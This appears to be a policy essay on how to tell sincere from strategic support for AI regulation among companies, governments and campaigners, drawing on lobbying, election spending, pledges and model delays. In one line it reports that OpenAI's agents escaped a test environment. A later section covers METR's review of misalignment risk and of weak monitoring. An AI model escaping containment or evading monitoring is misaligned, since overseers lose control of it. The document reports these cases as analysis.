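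However, companies with other motives would make the same call for rules. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, objected that the two leading companies were asking for limits on the entire sector, which could keep newcomers out. The threat of government action had also grown. Axios notes that the US government had intervened twice in those five weeks to restrict or delay access to advanced models, so p in the earlier example may have risen above 0.375.

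Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the employees' statement, but this committed them to very little. The employees asked the government to make sure that slowing down is possible later, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that such strong agreement between bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. But rivals can also agree because they both want to keep out newcomers.

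The details of the rule a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A company that mainly wants less pressure to race should accept a limit that restricts it as much as it restricts its rivals. If it supports only rules that it already meets and newcomers would struggle to meet, it more likely wants protection from competition.

### Warnings that rivals can read

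A company may also say less about a danger than it believes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company with proof that its own AI can do something dangerous. The company can warn the people who would defend against the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Although the warning is true and includes no other information about the company's technology, a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up, because advanced projects produce such findings more often.

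In Ding's numerical example, 70% of companies with a dangerous finding have an advanced project. A rival that speeds up gains 4 if the company's project is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't, so it speeds up only if it thinks the chance of an advanced project is at least 60%. If companies had to publish every finding, the rival would put that chance at 70% and always speed up.

When warnings are voluntary, advanced companies keep quiet more often than others because they lose 3 if the rival speeds up, while the others lose 1. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced companies with a finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival then puts the chance that a company issuing a warning is advanced at 60%, and it speeds up after about 61% of warnings. So a company may stay silent because it has a valuable lead, rather than because it has found nothing or does not care.

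If the benefit of warning is small enough, all companies may stay silent, because each expects its rival to take any warning as a sign of a lead. Ding considers this outcome fragile, since less advanced companies have the most to gain by warning.

Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders can prepare. If the rival speeds up, the probability rises by 4 points. The table shows the combined effect as the outside reward for warning increases. The results are averaged over all projects, most of which have no dangerous finding to report.

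| Outside reward for warning | Share of warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The first row, where the company gets no outside reward, matters most for judging sincerity. The company's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It would accept the drawbacks of warning only if it expected defenders to reduce the risk by more than a faster rival would increase it, so a warning is good evidence of real concern. Publicity or a subsidy weakens that evidence, because the company may be warning for the reward.

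In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding notes that Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". We cannot tell from the theoretical model whether he was right. Anthropic published some of Mythos's test results alongside the warning, so rivals could learn about its progress directly, and the company may have benefited from the publicity. Rivals do react to signs of progress. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

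A confidential channel to defenders would make it easier for companies to be honest. In Ding's example with a reward of 3.25, the channel reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. With this channel, the share of public warnings that cause a rival to speed up falls from 61% to 8%, companies report more of what they find, and the overall reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The public sees more warnings than before, but not the findings that companies send only through the confidential channel.

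### Governments at the bargaining table and at home

A government negotiating with a rival state may reject a deal it would be glad to have. Suppose it values no deal at 0, equal limits on both countries at 6, and equal limits with strict inspections at 8. If it admits that it would accept limits without inspections, the rival may never agree to inspections. Holding out for them is worth the risk if the talks have less than a 25% chance of collapsing, because 0.75 × 8 = 6. While the government holds out, it appears to outsiders to oppose limits on AI.

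Politicians also tell different audiences different things. Broockman found that when Mills toured Arkansas chambers of commerce in November 1965, he claimed credit for many new laws but never for Medicare, probably his greatest achievement. He had defended his record on Medicare to other audiences the year before. Broockman classes those audiences as elderly groups, but they were a Kiwanis convention and a Lions Club, service organisations that many businesspeople join. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the manufacturers' change of course.

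Responsible Statecraft describes policymakers who favour AI regulation until someone mentions China, and then say that American companies need to succeed. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". These policymakers may sincerely want both safety and a lead over China, and give more weight to whichever they were just asked about. A poll of legislators could therefore find a majority for or against the same rule, depending on which question came before it.

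### Campaigners, employees and the public

A campaign group's first demand is often larger than what it would accept. If it wants six weeks of testing and expects officials to split the difference with companies that ask for none, it should ask for twelve. The companies may also be willing to accept six. If so, an official who takes both positions literally will think the two sides are twelve weeks apart when both would accept six.

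Threats to withdraw support can also misstate a group's real preference. Liberal Democrats in Congress threatened to vote against the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act of 2010 unless it included a public insurance plan. Broockman treats them as people who preferred the reform, even without that plan, to no reform, and who made the threat to win concessions. An AI safety group that calls a bill worthless may likewise privately hope that it passes. But the tactic can fail if legislators take the group at its word and give up on the bill.

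One employee may sign an open letter because everyone on the team has signed, while another agrees with it but doesn't sign because they worry about promotion. Researchers can reduce such pressure with a list experiment. They show a random half of the staff three harmless statements, and the other half the same three plus "My employer releases models too early". Each person reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, about half of the staff agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

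Members of the public have less reason to mislead a pollster, but they give up nothing by answering. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The poll question did not measure what people would give up for slower progress. Some might change their answer if slowing down meant waiting longer for a new medicine.

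People's behaviour does not prove what they want either. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use a chatbot every day, because giving it up would be inconvenient and would not slow AI down. Like a company competing to develop AI, that person could sincerely support a rule for everyone but decline to act alone.

### What exercises and surveys can reveal

In a scenario exercise, participants play roles in an invented crisis and decide what to do. RAND runs such exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, players acted as leaders from those two groups and responded to challenges caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026).

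RAND has used exercises mainly to look for better policies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five of them with interviews and earlier research to study how business and civil society could reduce AI risks that governments are too slow to manage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another exercise, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the participants through a crisis. Girven says the aim is to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative.

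An exercise can reveal conflicts that a list of stated positions would not show. A player who supports a pause in principle may drop that support after learning that a rival will not stop, or that the pause would bankrupt a supplier. The organisers can then ask which fact changed the player's mind.

A choice made in a role-playing exercise is weaker evidence of what real leaders want. A player who delays a model loses no sales, and someone playing a chief executive may do what they imagine executives do, or what they wish executives would do. Players may also make responsible-sounding choices because others are watching. The number of groups is also small. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. If three out of four groups chose the same response to a crisis, the share of all similar groups that would choose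 it could plausibly be from about 19% to 99%, even if the four were a random sample.

Organisers could learn more about preferences by changing one fact at a time. They might tell a random half of the groups that a rival has accepted inspections and the other half that it has refused. If most groups hold back only when the rival has accepted, their support for caution depends on what others do. If they race in both cases, better inspections would not change their minds.

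Surveys can use the same method with many more people. Researchers could anonymously ask some company managers whether they would support mandatory testing if strict state laws were likely, and ask other managers the same question with no such laws expected. A large gap between the two groups would suggest strategic support. Managers might still give the answer they wanted the published results to show, and answering a questionnaire takes less thought than deciding to delay a real product.

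### Following positions as circumstances change

Broockman's test is to compare what people say before and after their circumstances change, and what they say to different audiences at the same time. Hacker and Pierson recommend a shortcut, inferring what a group wants from its interests, but scholars disagree about what those interests are, and managers may see them differently again. The sociologist Walter Korpi suggested that whoever first proposes a policy probably wants it. But Byrnes privately admitted that a plan he had drafted was a political move.

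The test works well for Medicare because the 1964 election transformed the programme's prospects within weeks, while the economy barely moved. Businesses' interests had little time to change, so a new political calculation best explains the new position.

Several things usually change at once for AI companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), between April and July 2026 Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, and the US government began to intervene in releases. A company that became more favourable to regulation in those months may have been more afraid of AI, of regulators, or of both.

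Companies' support for regulation would reveal more about their real preferences if strict laws became less likely while the danger remained. The company that values a light rule at 7 would stop supporting it once the probability of a strict law, p, fell below 0.375, while the one that values it at 11 would continue. Even this comparison can mislead, because an insincere company may keep supporting the rule to avoid looking inconsistent, and a sincere one may go quiet under a government that dislikes regulation.

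Without waiting for the threat to fade, researchers can compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells investors, and check what its trade associations lobby for. Some of the companies that backed the American carbon cap in 2009 stayed in associations that worked against it. Private documents also help, but researchers can misread them, as Swenson did with the letter to Byrnes.

### Costly signals and conditional commitments

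A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone without the preference it reveals. Suppose a six-week delay would cost each of two companies 30 in lost profit, but only one of them cares about safety. That company values the lower risk at 20, so its net cost is 10. If delaying earns a company 25 in goodwill from regulators and customers, only the one that cares will delay. If the goodwill is worth 40, both will, and the delay no longer distinguishes them. Outsiders therefore have to estimate both the profit a company gave up and the goodwill it gained.

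Governments can send such signals too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way is to "tie its hands" by promising this publicly, so that it would suffer if it broke its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

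Patell and Guest describe two deeper problems. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain once it has far more powerful AI, so a country that meant to break its promise could wait until then. Intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or great power tempts the current ones. Both problems also apply to companies. A delay this year is some evidence of what the present managers want, but much weaker evidence of what their successors would do with a decisive lead.

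In a conditional commitment, a company says what it will do if its rivals do the same. This suits a company that wants restraint but can't risk slowing down alone. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. Calling for a mechanism commits a company to less than agreeing to obey one. Even a firm promise can involve little sacrifice if its condition is unlikely to be met. If pausing would cost a company 100 and there is a 1% chance that all its rivals agree, the expected cost is only 1, which a little good publicity would offset.

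Each company could make its promise to be careful more serious by leaving a deposit with an independent body, which it would lose for cheating. In the two-company game with a loss of 100, a company gains 10.5 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 18 if its rival goes fast too. A deposit of 11 would therefore be enough only if each company trusted the other to be careful. With a deposit of 20, each would do better by keeping its word whatever the other did. Neither would then need to know what the other really wanted, but the independent body would have to be able to detect cheating.

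The deposit would also have to grow with the prize. If a breakthrough made winning ten times as valuable, the gain from cheating on a careful rival would rise from 10.5 to 195, and a deposit of 20 would no longer deter cheating. The companies could agree in advance to raise their deposits as AI advances, but the company closest to a breakthrough would have the strongest reason to refuse.

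## How statements have compared with conduct

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a California bill that required no licence. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since Altman had a federal agency in mind and OpenAI objected to a state acting alone. But a company's statements about regulation should be read with the likelihood of legislation in mind. Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law in 2023, while the California bill was about to reach the governor when OpenAI opposed it.

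### Positions as laws came closer

By 2022 the European Union was almost certain to pass a binding AI law, and companies argued mainly about what it would cover. That year OpenAI asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Time magazine revealed the request in June 2023, when Altman had been touring the world calling for regulation. Late in the negotiations, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany helped persuade their governments to resist binding rules for general-purpose models. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert who described industry attempts to widen the law's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

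The final law puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models but does not class all of those models as high-risk. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is weak evidence that a company liked the rules, because the law bound it either way. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence of its view, because it gave up the simplest way to show compliance.

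In California, the likely alternative to a state law was no law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Anthropic as "Support If Amended". Anthropic asked legislators to cut back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and the legislators made many of the changes it wanted. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

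OpenAI said it objected because rules for advanced models should be federal. In March 2025, it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. If federal rules had been its main concern, it would likely have pressed for a federal law with real duties, so the request better fits a wish for fewer rules.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the audits. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Both already published safety frameworks, so the law would add little to either company's costs. OpenAI was probably more worried that the other 49 states could follow California in writing rules for AI developers. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the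 legislature had passed it.

New York's legislature had by then passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised it. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. OpenAI had taken a different stance on SB 53 a few months earlier, but its preferences need not have changed much. California's law was already signed, so a similar one in New York would add little to OpenAI's obligations, and it was better for the company than the stricter bill.

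### The fight over pre-emption

The companies differ most clearly on federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state ones. Meta and OpenAI supported it, Google wanted it together with a light federal framework, and Anthropic opposed it. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years without offering federal rules in its place. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Five months later, many of the ban's supporters cheered President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

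*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* infers from this record that the industry would prefer no new rules and finds the patchwork of state laws a tolerable second best. It argues that if the patchwork were as harmful as companies say, they would accept meaningful federal rules in exchange for pre-emption, and most have not. It adds that US AI start-ups raised $211 billion of venture capital in 2025, 85% more than the year before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that state laws are severely holding the industry back.

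The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose a company values no rules at 10, a federal law with real duties at 5 and the patchwork at 4. It likes the patchwork least. If it turns down the federal law and has a probability q of later winning pre-emption with no duties attached, turning it down is worth:

10q + 4 × (1 − q) = 4 + 6q

This is more than 5 when q is above about 17%, so a company that truly hates the patchwork may refuse a compromise because it expects a better offer. The investment figures have a similar weakness, since investors may have expected Congress to override the state laws, several of which had barely taken effect.

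Anthropic's record is more consistent, but not entirely. It supported transparency laws and resisted pre-emption when its largest rivals did the opposite. It was less supportive of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which went further. By November 2026 it was asking for much more. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

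Strategic support does not explain Anthropic's request for a speed limit well, because the company faced no threat of a harsher federal law. But a company leading the race might still gain from a speed limit. Asking for a law that the White House opposes also carries less risk than asking for one that is about to pass, so Anthropic's reaction to a speed limit with a real chance of becoming law would be better evidence than its request.

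### What lobbyists and election money can show

Lobbying records list who tried to influence the government, but rarely what they asked for. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists in 2025. Companies and their trade groups made 82% of the hires. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

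Someone who mentioned AI once in a year of tax lobbying counts as a full AI lobbyist, and the count doesn't separate lobbyists who ask for compulsory testing from those who ask for none. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their figures show that business has far more lobbyists, but not that those lobbyists stopped a law that would otherwise have passed.

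Election spending is clearer evidence of which policies donors favor, because they choose sides. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

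The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

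Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. More than $21 million of this was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, although it supported the weakened version of his law. CNBC reports that it opposed him largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

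This is close to a textbook case of strategic support. Leading the Future could accept the final law because the alternative was the stricter bill, and it then tried to defeat Bores, who might propose another strict one. Its campaign would also have shown other legislators that they could be targeted for proposing strict bills. Bores lost the primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

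In the November elections both sides were more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", lost.

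According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Other totals measure different things. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports $48 million from safety groups and individual donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and leading figures to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. That sum includes gifts from both Anthropic and the funders of Leading the Future, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

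A high win rate is weak evidence of influence. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, built a similar record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money given to a likely winner buys goodwill, and the donor may care little about that candidate's views on AI.

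The results also did not test whether voters punish opponents of AI regulation, though the director of Guardrails Alliance, a safety group, had hoped they would. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so a swing against the party may explain their defeats just as well as AI does.

Anthropic's $40 million gift was large, but it equaled only about 0.7% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A company that expected to gain slightly from regulation might pay that much without caring about safety. But Curi reports that Trump's allies attacked Anthropic and the safety advocates around it, so the gift probably did the company more political than financial harm. That makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

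Curi also reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an internal revolt at the company. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Many OpenAI staff opposed the campaign Brockman was funding, so an executive's donations may not reflect what the whole company wants.

### Two studies of regulatory capture

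Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture, a stronger charge than lobbying, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think US policy on such AI had been captured, but many worried about the industry's influence. The experts feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules that would keep out newcomers. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda.

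In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and settled on 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common argument against regulation, found in 16% of the articles, was that it stifles innovation.

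The choice of articles affected the result. Twenty-five of the 100 came from a collection researchers had assembled of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI law. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. The Reuters figure is a better guide to ordinary news coverage, but much lobbying is never reported.

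Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics change laws. Several of the mechanisms would count as capture under Wei's definition only if a harmful policy followed. The study also does not compare what each company said with what it did. A company that tells reporters that regulation stifles innovation and then lobbies against a bill is acting consistently with its statements.

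### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. A team including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to check how well the companies had kept them (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Two researchers scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

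The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The companies did best on promises that also help sell a product.

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports uses its models are not suitable for | 15 |
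| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares safety information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps the public understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The individual scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two thirds, and the remaining two must have scored one third each, for an average of 16.7%.

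These scores are based on published evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get a zero, even though it might have good reason for keeping quiet. Some scores are generous, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content. The study also has no measurements from before the commitments, so we can't tell whether a company changed its behaviour or signed up to what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues found that the first group of signers averaged 69% and the second 45%, and they suspect that the first group's existing practices already fit the commitments better.

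### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI also promised to give 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team working on how to control AI smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%.

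OpenAI has not published figures that would show how far short of its promise it fell. The promise was also vague, since 20% of the compute spread over four years could mean 5% each year. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's compute grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total by then.

The leaders may have meant the promise when they made it in July 2023. It helped recruit researchers, and they had to give up almost nothing for it at the time. Keeping it later meant giving the team chips that product teams also wanted. Later promises of compute would be easier to check if they named a yearly amount and an outside body to verify it.

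### The delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI lost something by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but probably not much. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after the planned October launch.

The sincere explanation has good support because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, but the model's faults would also have annoyed customers. The timing was politically convenient too, since news of the decision came out on September 28, the day before Altman signed the White House Accord's safety promises. Safety, business and politics all favored the decision, so it does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to outsiders but reliable for paying customers.

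Anthropic's delay is more informative in this respect. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The pause on releases is probably the most expensive of these steps for a company with paying customers, although its cost depends on how long the filters take to improve.

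The delay also had commercial and political benefits for Anthropic. A company in the lead can lose a few weeks and stay ahead, and better security protects its most valuable property from rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei announced the delay alongside a call for new legislation. That call is more persuasive from a company that has just slowed down itself. But Anthropic could have had most of that credit by giving up less, so the delay is fairly good evidence that its present leaders will give up some speed for safety.

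It is much weaker evidence that the delay made anyone safer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. An effect that small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue in the meantime. The estimate also suggests that Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of its lead. The extra time for security work could still be useful.

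In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and that companies should therefore pause research as soon as possible. Someone who shared the forecasters' beliefs and chose a six-week delay would care little about safety. Amodei, who rejects a pause, does not share those beliefs, so the short delay may reflect his estimate of the danger more than how much he is willing to give up.

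### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evaluator METR published a review of the claim on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

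METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. It thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. The review still suggests overconfidence more than bad faith, because a company trying to hide its weaknesses would not have wanted an outside critic to see those examples.

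If low capability is the main thing limiting the risk, each stronger model removes some of that protection, so Anthropic had a sound reason to delay training the next one and improve its safeguards first. METR's criticism may also have contributed to the delay, which came within weeks of it, but the timing doesn't establish that.

### Two governors and a campaign group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers, so that objection does not explain why he treated the two bills differently. SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements on companies, with no audits and little new liability, and California's economy depends heavily on those companies. He may also have trusted it more because a panel of experts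 he had appointed helped shape it.

Hochul pressed for the changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act, then signed it when she could have vetoed it. Her actions show that she preferred the weakened act both to the version the legislature had passed and to no law. It is harder to tell what she would have signed without pressure from the industry or from Washington. Trump had issued his order against state AI laws shortly before she signed, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend than one that stood alone.

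Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funds, has fought federal pre-emption of state laws. Its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that he would accept pre-emption if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach". Like the companies' positions, the group's defence of state laws depends on what would replace them. This is reasonable for a group that wants strong rules and does not mind whether the states or Washington write them. It would seem less reasonable if the group accepted a weak federal law that suited Anthropic.

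Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, even though the head of policy at Anthropic, one of the group's funders, had criticised his original bill. That is some evidence that the group is independent of Anthropic, although by 2026 Anthropic itself wanted stronger rules. Anthropic's ban on using its money for elections is less reassuring than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education lets the group spend other donations on candidates.

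The group also began a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). It would have had little reason to spend so much on persuading sceptics if it mainly wanted to please existing supporters of regulation. But Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic announced its own gifts. Without the full list, outsiders cannot check whether the group's positions match its donors' interests, as campaigners routinely do with companies.
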